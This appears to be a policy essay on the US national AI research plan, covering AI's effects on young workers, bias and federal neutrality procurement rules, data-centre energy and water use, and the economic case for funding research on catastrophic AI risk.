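Studies published in 2026 disagree about how far this has gone. Economists call a job exposed to AI if AI could do many of its tasks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford University, August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to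 *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure, so AI can't explain the whole decline there.

The findings conflict less than they appear to. An employer can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and the effect would show up among young people long before it changed total employment. Separating the effects of AI from those of a weak job market will require better records of which firms use AI and for what.

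The Trump administration also wants more data. In the AI Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, the White House told the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effect on jobs and wages using data they already collect. It also called for an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department to plan for a range of outcomes, and for money to retrain workers who lose their jobs. GCRI and the administration are closer on labour than on most social questions. But GCRI also wanted engineers to consider workers when they design a system, and the research hub would not fund design work such as building a fairer scheduling program.

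### People and animals left out

GCRI also wanted a wider range of people to take part in debates on AI ethics. It pointed out that published ethics guidelines come overwhelmingly from North American and European organisations, many of which barely consulted the public. Indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups may see the issues differently.

Agreement is harder to reach with more participants, but leaving people out can produce a false agreement. If the ambulance vote excluded the farm families, who have the most to lose, nobody would choose the 30-minute limit, because both remaining groups prefer the shortest average response time.

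GCRI named the moral status of nonhumans as another gap. Baum discusses livestock, which robots already manage in some places. A robot that learned its values only from farm managers might treat animals worse than a farmhand who felt sorry for them. A robot that also considered the animals' interests might find ways to treat them better without producing less food, but Baum concedes that it might not, and that in the extreme case it could decide to set them free. Designers also can't survey animals about their interests, so they would have to interpret the animals' behaviour or brain scans, or appoint a human to speak for them, as they would for people not yet born.

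GCRI asked only for open debate about whose interests and values AI should serve. A sceptic can fairly object to giving farm animals a share of control, since a democratic government spends taxes on behalf of its citizens, who have not voted for that. Agencies could still fund better ways to measure the animals' distress without settling what people owe them.

### Bias as a civil-rights problem and as a fault

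Bias researchers study whether a system treats groups of people differently without good reason. In one test, they submit the same job application twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans, and compare the scores.

In its comments on the AI Action Plan, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties, argued that federal agencies should test their AI systems before and after deployment, including for bias based on protected characteristics such as race. Agencies had reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024. The Center also wanted NIST's standards to address current harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, alongside the risk that AI could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

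The Center chose its arguments to suit its audience. It traced its principles to two executive orders from Trump's first term that told agencies to protect civil liberties when using AI. It also presented bias as a practical fault, since a biased police system wastes investigators' time on the wrong suspect and may send an innocent person to jail. This argument seems right, though incomplete. A system that makes more mistakes about one group is worse, whatever one thinks of diversity programmes.

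Engineers can't settle every question of bias by improving accuracy. For example, a bank that uses a program to predict who will repay a loan could require that a given score mean the same chance of repayment in every group. It could also require that the program wrongly reject the same share of good borrowers in every group. If the groups repay at different rates, the program generally can't meet both requirements unless its predictions are perfect. Choosing between them is a value judgement, which partly supports the complaint that bias research is never purely technical.

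### The case for faster adoption

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, believes the plan focuses too much on preventing harm. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*, a response to the 2025 request, recommend making "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research. ITIF argues that a safe system may still be hard to use or expensive to spread. For example, a safe diagnostic tool doesn't help a clinic's patients if the clinic never adopts it.

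ITIF describes Pingoo AI, a chatbot that the Veterans Health Administration is trying out as a source of health information for veterans with diabetes. If officials decided that reliability mattered most, they would find many ways to improve it, such as better document searches, filters for invented facts and warnings when the system is unsure, but little research on which of these helps most. ITIF wants the plan to fund that research.

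It also recommends research on producing new data, as well as sharing existing data. One possibility is synthetic data, which AI models generate. Early studies suggest it can improve diagnosis for under-represented groups if the quality is high, but models tend to leave out rare cases and generate false information.

ITIF probably exaggerates how much concern about risk dominates the plan, since the 2023 update gives far more space to long-term investment than to safety. ITIF's practical proposals are also closer to the Center's than its slogans suggest. ITIF would connect design choices to outcomes including fairness, and better data on neglected groups would reduce bias.

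The two would be more likely to disagree about a tool that looks useful but might fail some of its users. Adopting a medical tool too soon harms the patients it misleads, but patients it would have helped are also harmed if it is delayed. ITIF is right that plans often leave out the patients harmed by delay. But fast adoption doesn't guarantee that the public gains, since an employer can adopt scheduling software quickly and keep the benefits for itself.

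### Neutrality by executive order

The Trump administration also treats bias in AI as a serious problem, but it mainly means political bias introduced by developers. In the Action Plan text held by AGORA, the White House argued that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so developers should build it with free speech in mind. It wanted the government to contract only with developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

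On the day the Action Plan came out, the president signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on the large language models that federal agencies buy. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI and gives examples, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures.

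Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them not to slant answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the standing instructions it gives the model. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time pays the cost of removing the model.

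The order covers purchases, not research grants, but it suggests how the administration would answer GCRI's question. In this view, a model should serve its user, writing a partisan speech if asked, and the developer should not add political values of its own.

Supporters have a reasonable case. The examples of Vikings and popes appear to refer to Google's Gemini, and Google suspended that model's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after similar errors. A government that serves voters of every party shouldn't buy a model with hidden political leanings.

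Critics can point out that the order's own list of DEI ideas includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study with data. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names slightly less often. An official might call a model ideological for accurately reporting this result. Somebody also has to decide what a neutral answer is, which again raises Baum's questions about whose views the answer should be neutral between and how anyone would find the middle.

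### From the order to the contracts

The president left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its director set them out in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

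For some uses, an agency can request more, such as results from bias tests that compare answers to paired prompts on political topics. Vought also expects similar documentation for models that agencies develop themselves, so the principles could directly affect some publicly funded AI. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026), a large research funder as well as a buyer, issued its own guidance in May.

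Lawfare called the memo a good starting point but criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second criticism is weaker, because Vought did tell agencies to revise existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

Officials weakened the principles somewhat when they turned them into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause in 2026. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version GSA issued that autumn dropped the ban on partisan judgements and most references to the principles (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable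 efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but could not tell what "ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still put political pressure on vendors, but had less room to do so than under the drafts.

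The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), its acquisition policy chief told buyers on 20 October 2026 that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template contract language that they may adapt.

### The risk framework and the grants

The White House has also tried to change the vocabulary of federal AI policy, with its instruction to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from NIST's risk framework. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in March and still described it as in progress in a website notice in August. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) warns that AI systems can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.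 The White House did not include bias among the references to remove, so much of this language could survive.

A defender of the change could argue that a voluntary framework works only if companies of all political leanings trust it, and that contested terms reduce that trust. Critics can answer that the harms will remain after NIST deletes the terms, and that companies will find those harms harder to discuss.

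Research cuts like those NSF made in 2025 are more damaging. AI bias is a separate subject from DEI, but a study of whether a medical system works equally well for Black and white patients could easily look like DEI to an official with a list of forbidden terms.

The administration needs this research for its own policy. Researchers can compare a model's answers about two politicians in much the same way as its scores for two job applicants, and federal buyers now want the results of such tests. Companies should pay to test their own products, but a vendor that designs and marks its own test can choose an easy one, so the government also needs independent researchers who know how to write rigorous tests.

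## How should the plan deal with AI's energy use and environmental damage?

In its 2022 letter, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) raised energy use under three of the plan's eight strategies. It criticized researchers for often building larger neural networks to gain accuracy "without regard for the adverse energy resource and climate change consequences". GCRI saw this as a collective action problem, in which developers acting in their own interest produce a result that is worse for everyone. A company that trains a smaller model to limit climate damage may fall behind rivals that don't.

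"Without regard" is too strong for companies, which have a reason to save electricity because they pay for it. But they pay for little of the climate damage that power plants cause, and an academic trying to get the top score on a test may never see the electricity bill. GCRI also focused on the size of models, while most of AI's electricity is now used to run them.

### Where the burden comes from

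To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through thousands of chips, often for weeks. The trained model also uses electricity each time it answers a question. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training used about 35 per cent of the power that AI servers drew in 2024, and they expect that share to fall to roughly 20 per cent by 2030.

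The chips turn this electricity into heat, so data centres need cooling. Smith and colleagues estimate that in US data centres that serve AI, cooling and power-supply losses add 14.5 per cent to the electricity the computers use. The average for all US data centres is 45 per cent. AI data centres are therefore fairly efficient buildings, and the problem is how much computing they do.

Cooling systems that evaporate water generally need less electricity than systems that use only air, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). An operator who saves water may therefore use more electricity, and many power plants evaporate water to generate it. The US figures for data centres exclude the power, very pure water and hazardous chemicals needed by chip factories, many of which are in Asia.

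### The newest figures

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the national total. One terawatt-hour is enough to power roughly 95,000 American homes for a year. The estimate covers email, video and other ordinary computing as well as AI. In the main forecast, the total more than triples by 2030, when AI servers use 55 per cent of it.

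| Assumptions for 2030 | Electricity (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 649 | 11.8% |
| Companies install 15 per cent fewer AI chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| AI servers run harder and draw more power when idle | 782 | 14.2% |
| Every assumption at its lowest | 521 | 9.5% |
| Every assumption at its highest | 843 | 15.3% |

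Other forecasts differ even more. Smith and colleagues cite a range of about 390 to 800 TWh from the Electric Power Research Institute and an early 2025 forecast of about 430 TWh from the International Energy Agency. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, projects in its 2026 outlook that servers alone will use between 446 and 818 TWh by 2050. In the Berkeley forecast, servers use about 425 TWh by 2030, so the two forecasts differ by up to 20 years on when the country will reach that level.

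Some caution about the Berkeley forecast is also reasonable. Its figure for 2024 is at the low end of the range that the same laboratory had published in December 2024, in Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*.

The effect on the climate depends on which power plants supply the electricity. At roughly 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the recent US average, using 192 TWh a year would emit about 70 million tonnes. Emissions per kilowatt-hour would be higher than this average for a data centre powered by a gas plant beside it and lower for one that ran on new wind farms.

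US data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014, according to an estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. The power plants that supply them use about 12 times as much, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), which again uses Berkeley figures. A Harvard study of 472 large data centres found a smaller gap, with about three-quarters of the water going to electricity generation (Salata Institute, 2026, *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers*). Both agree that cleaner electricity, from wind or solar, would save more water than better cooling.

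### Research that the plan could pay for

The plan should probably put better measurement first, because nobody knows how many data centres the US has. Estimates run from about 1,500 to nearly 5,000, according to the Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group.

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey, starting in 2027, of data centres with at least one megawatt of computing capacity. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA's notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer, although the agency's head had earlier told senators that its trial surveys were a step towards a "nationwide mandatory survey". EIA would publish only combined totals, so a town could not look up figures for a local data centre.

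A survey can't resolve the largest single uncertainty in the Berkeley forecast, which is how much power AI servers draw when idle. If a server runs at full power 20 per cent of the time and draws 20 per cent of that power when idle, it averages 36 per cent of full power and uses almost half of its electricity while idle. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle servers might draw 50 per cent of full power, which would raise the average to 60 per cent and the idle share of electricity to two-thirds. A hardware designer at a large chip company supported the lower estimate of idle power. Federal laboratories could settle the question by measuring servers in real commercial use, if companies let them in, and publishing the results.

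The plan could also fund better measures of energy and water use. The usual score for a data center's energy efficiency divides all the electricity the building uses by the amount that reaches the computers, so a building full of idle servers can get an excellent score. The usual score for water leaves out the water used by power plants, so an operator can improve it by switching to air cooling and buying more electricity. NIST could develop measures that count useful work and off-site water, and agencies could ask grant holders to report the energy their projects use. The plan can't make companies disclose anything, but legislators could require them to report using a good standard if one existed.

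Efficient algorithms and hardware are the most familiar research topic. A team might train a small model to do one job as well as a large general one, or design chips that move data shorter distances. Smith and colleagues propose extending this work to scheduling, backup power and cooling. Companies already have a financial reason to do much of this research, so public money would achieve more if it funded methods that are too speculative for industry or that no single company could keep to itself.

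Power companies build enough capacity to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so a data centre that could pause some of its work for those few hours would need less new equipment. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the grid, has found that this kind of flexibility helps, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. But a company can pause training far more easily than it can make customers wait for an answer. If training falls to 20 per cent of AI's power use, researchers will have to find flexibility elsewhere, for example in large jobs that can run overnight.

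Research on siting and local effects would help the communities that host data centres. The Congressional Research Service quotes an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre may consume as much water a day as 2,600 households. That much water use matters little beside a large river but could matter a great deal in a dry county in August, when cooling needs peak. The Pacific Institute finds that data centres are spreading into water-scarce and rural areas. ITIF replies that new cooling systems need little or no water. Both can be right, since older systems will run for years. A local study could establish which kind of system a town is getting and how much water its power plants will need. Studies could also track household electricity bills, noise and exhaust from backup generators.

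### Why efficiency may not be enough

Halving the energy each AI task takes lowers total energy use only if the number of tasks less than doubles. Suppose people ask an AI service a million questions a day and each takes 2 watt-hours, for a daily total of 2 megawatt-hours. If engineers halve the energy per question, the total falls to 1 megawatt-hour if use stays the same but rises to 3 megawatt-hours if use triples.

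Economists call it a rebound when people use more of something because it has become cheaper to run. But not all growth in use is rebound. If the service would have grown to two million questions a day anyway, the old system would have needed 4 megawatt-hours, so the engineers' improvement still saved 1 megawatt-hour. If use would not have grown without the improvement, the improvement caused the whole increase. The electricity bill is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of how much use would have grown otherwise.

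Demand for AI computing is clearly growing faster than its energy efficiency. Each generation of hardware does more computing per unit of energy, but Smith and colleagues find that rising demand "more than offset[s]" the gain. The EIA also expects growth in commercial computing to outpace efficiency improvements, which held down electricity use in the past. Neither source shows how much of the growth is rebound, meaning extra use caused by the efficiency gains themselves.

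Relying on efficiency alone therefore can't guarantee that AI will use less energy in total. It would allow more computing for the same energy, which is worth having, and would probably keep the total lower than it would otherwise be. The plan should at least have projects report total energy as well as energy per task, and fund research on how much use grows when AI gets cheaper. Bringing the total down would take cleaner power, prices that include environmental damage, or limits on construction. Those are decisions for Congress, the states and regulators, though researchers could estimate what each measure would achieve.

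### From sustainability to supply

The 2023 plan covers these problems in five sentences at the end of Strategy 1. In it, the National Science and Technology Council expected AI to increase environmental impacts "dramatically" and saw an "urgent need" for algorithms and systems designed with resources in mind. It wanted researchers to put sustainability "on equal standing with performance". That is close to what GCRI had asked for, and it goes further by asking researchers to look beyond energy use. But the plan's passage sets no target and names no agency to do the work.

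Since 2025, federal policy on AI's energy use has aimed mainly to supply more electricity. The president ordered agencies to speed up environmental permits for data centres and to offer federal land for building them. The Wilson Center reports that an expansion in Richmond and a campus in Ohio have entered FAST-41, a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects, and that the Energy Department has announced about $1.9 billion to upgrade power lines. As of late August 2026, the Center could find no data centres completed, power delivered or permitting times shortened as a result of the AI Action Plan.

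Congress has since gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the president signed on 3 December 2026 (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*). The act is meant to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines and to make data centres pay for their energy costs (ABC News, 2026, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*). Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, expects it to help both renewable energy and fossil fuels. Faster reviews help gas pipelines as well as wind farms waiting for power lines. This may explain the split among climate and environmental groups reported in *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

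The act also helps with measurement. Congress told EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, one of its regular surveys, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

Some environmental research can therefore continue if it is presented as serving another goal. The Energy Department paid for the 2026 Berkeley report, whose stated purpose includes helping "enable the continued deployment of AI technologies". A commenter who wants the next plan to cover flexible data centres could strengthen the case by mentioning blackouts and household bills. Emissions research is harder to present this way, and officials who care only about supply have little reason to fund it.

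### What voters did in November 2026

Even if federal permits come faster, a town that controls its own zoning can still block data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and all but one of the votes went against data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three other communities banned all data centres.

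These places are not a fair sample of the country, since a town where nobody objected had little reason to hold a vote. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Voters complained about water, noise, land and pressure on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger over utility bills and pollution.

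Research could show them whether a particular project is likely to raise their bills. It could also track what happens after a ban, because a company that moves to the next county still produces emissions there. The research may not change their minds, and it shouldn't be designed to.

### Savings elsewhere

Supporters of AI reply that it may cut more emissions in the rest of the economy than it causes. AI can run a building's heating more precisely, plan shorter delivery routes or help a grid operator predict the wind. The Council's 2023 plan includes an example from computing, in which AI predicts how supercomputers will use resources and adjusts them as they run, but it gives no figure for the saving.

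In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, far more than data centres emit, in a scenario of wide adoption across industry, transport and buildings. But the agency saw no momentum towards adoption on that scale.

The savings would have to be large to offset AI's own electricity use. In the main Berkeley forecast, AI servers use about 357 TWh in 2030. Through electricity savings alone, AI would have to cut electricity use in the rest of the country by about 7 per cent. Savings in petrol or gas would count too, as would savings abroad. However, better traffic control may encourage people to drive more, and oil companies can use AI to find oil.

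So the reply is plausible but rests mostly on projections, and it doesn't help a town that is short of water. The plan could fund trials to gather the missing evidence. An agency could install AI controls in half of a group of similar buildings, leave the rest unchanged, and compare their energy bills after a year, counting the electricity the AI itself uses. The federal government owns plenty of buildings where it could try this.

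## Why should a research plan concern itself with catastrophic risk?

The electricity that AI uses shows up on a meter. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the case for spending public money to prevent one has to rest on forecasts, models and small experiments. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) made part of this case in its 2022 letter, in its comments on Strategy 4 (safety and security) and Strategy 8 (partnerships). The full argument has five premises:

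1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The harm from AI grows as people use it more often and for more important things.
3. Companies and governments do too little safety research if left to themselves.
4. Publicly funded research can help in time.
5. That research won't speed up dangerous AI by more than it reduces the danger.

The argument could survive without the second premise, which mainly adds urgency, but it needs the other four.

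### AI could cause a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. Their estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median answer of four leading AI models to a similar question.

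| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median estimate was a 62 per cent chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

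Some people who build AI give much higher figures for much worse outcomes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

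These estimates can't all be right. Hubinger's figure is at least five times the expert panel's for 2050, although it covers less than half as many years and counts only disasters that nobody survives. The panel may have underestimated the risk. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that AI progressed faster than experts expected. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were less accurate than the experts. These errors are a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, though someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

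Experiments give a less alarming picture of one widely feared danger, that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were given eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off.

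Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

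The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, or the effect of AI combined with extra tools, such as software that automates laboratory work. The best models of December 2026 are well over a year ahead of those in the trial.

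A government can act sensibly on a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe if its decision would be the same across most of the range. The economist Tim Harford distrusts attempts to give catastrophe a probability, and suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that people who find the question too complicated "just make up a number". This fairly describes some of the individual estimates.

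*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) shows how to estimate what avoiding such a risk is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose the expert panel's 2 per cent forecast for 2050 is right and the catastrophe would kill exactly a tenth of humanity. Each person would then have a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in it. Avoiding that risk would be worth $20,000 to each American, or about $6.8 trillion for all 340 million. If the panel's forecast is ten times too high, avoiding the risk would still be worth $680 billion.

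Jones starts from a higher risk, a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce it makes sense in most scenarios, even when future generations are given no weight. The exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

This method can justify spending on any imaginary danger if the danger is terrible enough, so the source of the estimates matters. The low estimates come from a panel of experts who were free to answer zero, and many of the high ones come from people who build the systems.

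### Harm grows with use and with the stakes

GCRI argued that as AI spreads, harm could become more frequent because people use it more, and more severe because they use it where more is at stake. These two effects multiply. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake once in a million decisions, and each mistake costs $1,000. At a million decisions a year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If use grows a thousandfold, the expected loss is $1 million. If people then move the system from sorting photographs to running chemical plants, where a mistake costs $1 million, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, even though the system is as reliable as before.

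This sum treats mistakes as independent, and they may not be. GCRI was also concerned about general-purpose systems that many sectors share. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, answered the same request for comments in March 2022. It pointed out that developers build on a few common software libraries, datasets and pre-trained models. A weakness in one of them can end up in products whose designers don't know it is there. A thousand mistakes spread over a year may be tolerable, but a shared fault that causes all of them in one afternoon could be catastrophic.

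Aviation seems to contradict the premise, because airlines carry many times more passengers than in the early 1970s, yet fewer people die in crashes each year. Deaths fell because engineers and regulators learned from each accident. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect the same of AI, with smaller disasters leading governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

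But learning from aviation accidents depends on public investigators spending months on a single crash, and on aircraft designs changing slowly enough for the lessons to stay useful. AI models change every few months, and optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Learning from accidents also works only if the first accident is small enough to learn from. The premise therefore holds for AI whose use grows faster than the safety work, and GCRI recommended research that keeps up. It expected some existing safety methods to keep working as AI advances and others to need redesigning.

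GCRI added that safer AI would bring economic benefits, because people could use it in more sensitive settings. This is probably right, but using AI in those settings offsets some of the gain in safety and can even outweigh it. If engineers make a system ten times more reliable and its owners then use it where mistakes do a hundred times more harm, the expected harm is ten times larger than before.

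### A company that bears a twentieth of the cost

Companies have good reasons to make their products safe. For example, a company whose chatbot insults customers loses business. These reasons get weaker as the possible harm gets larger, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

Suppose a company worth $5 billion has an AI system with a 1 per cent chance this year of causing a disaster that would cost the country $100 billion. If the disaster happened, courts could take the company's $5 billion, and other people would bear the remaining $95 billion. The company can choose among four safety projects, each of which would lower the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 million to the company and $200 million to the country.

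| Project | Cost | Worth to the company | Worth to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| B | $40 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| C | $150 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| D | $300 million | $10 million | $200 million |

The company pays for project A and stops, which leaves a 0.8 per cent chance of disaster. The country would also want B and C, which would bring total spending to $198 million and lower the chance to 0.4 per cent. Stopping at A leaves the country $210 million worse off than it would be with all three. Project D costs more than it's worth to anyone, so a sensible government would leave some risk in place.

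The example also shows where public money would do the most good. If the government paid for project A, it would only save the company $8 million. Its grants should go to B and C, which are worth doing but which no company would pay for. In practice, officials don't have the figures in the table, and companies have a strong incentive to present projects like A as projects like B.

Unlike a safety valve or a fire door, a published method for making AI safer is free for a company's rivals to use. That is good for the public but makes the research a poor investment for the company that paid for it.

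*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety and calls the underinvestment "colossal". CSET cited estimates that less than 1 per cent of AI research deals with security. A small share doesn't prove that there is too little research, since fire safety is also a small part of architecture. The figures also leave out unpublished work inside companies.

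Company pledges suggest that insiders also see a gap. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. The commitment was meant to run for four years, but the company disbanded the team responsible within a year.

Liability and regulation are only partial remedies. A company that had to pay for the whole disaster would fund B and C itself, so liability would help with the smaller disasters. The largest AI companies are worth far more than $5 billion and could pay for a good deal of damage, but no company could compensate a tenth of humanity. Regulators need research to learn which precautions work before they can require them.

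### A race between two companies

Competition makes the shortfall worse. In a hypothetical race, two companies are trying to build a very capable AI system, and the first to finish wins $100 billion. Each can be careful or cut safety work to go faster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts safety work, it wins 80 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster is 2 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if one cuts safety work and 40 per cent if both do. A disaster makes the prize worthless.

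| | Company B is careful | Company B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A expects $49 billion, B $49 billion | A expects $16 billion, B $64 billion |
| **Company A cuts safety** | A expects $64 billion, B $16 billion | A expects $30 billion, B $30 billion |

If B is careful, A expects $64 billion from cutting safety and $49 billion from being careful. If B cuts safety, A expects $30 billion from cutting it too and $16 billion from being careful. A therefore does better by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut, and each expects $30 billion, when each could have expected $49 billion if both had been careful. The public faces a 40 per cent chance of disaster and has no share in the prize.

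The best-known model of an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains and extends. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how, when one of several companies spends less on safety, it moves ahead of the others and gives them a reason to spend less too. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth the risk.

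People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Appetite for risk alone didn't explain their choices. However, the game was simple, and no lives were at stake.

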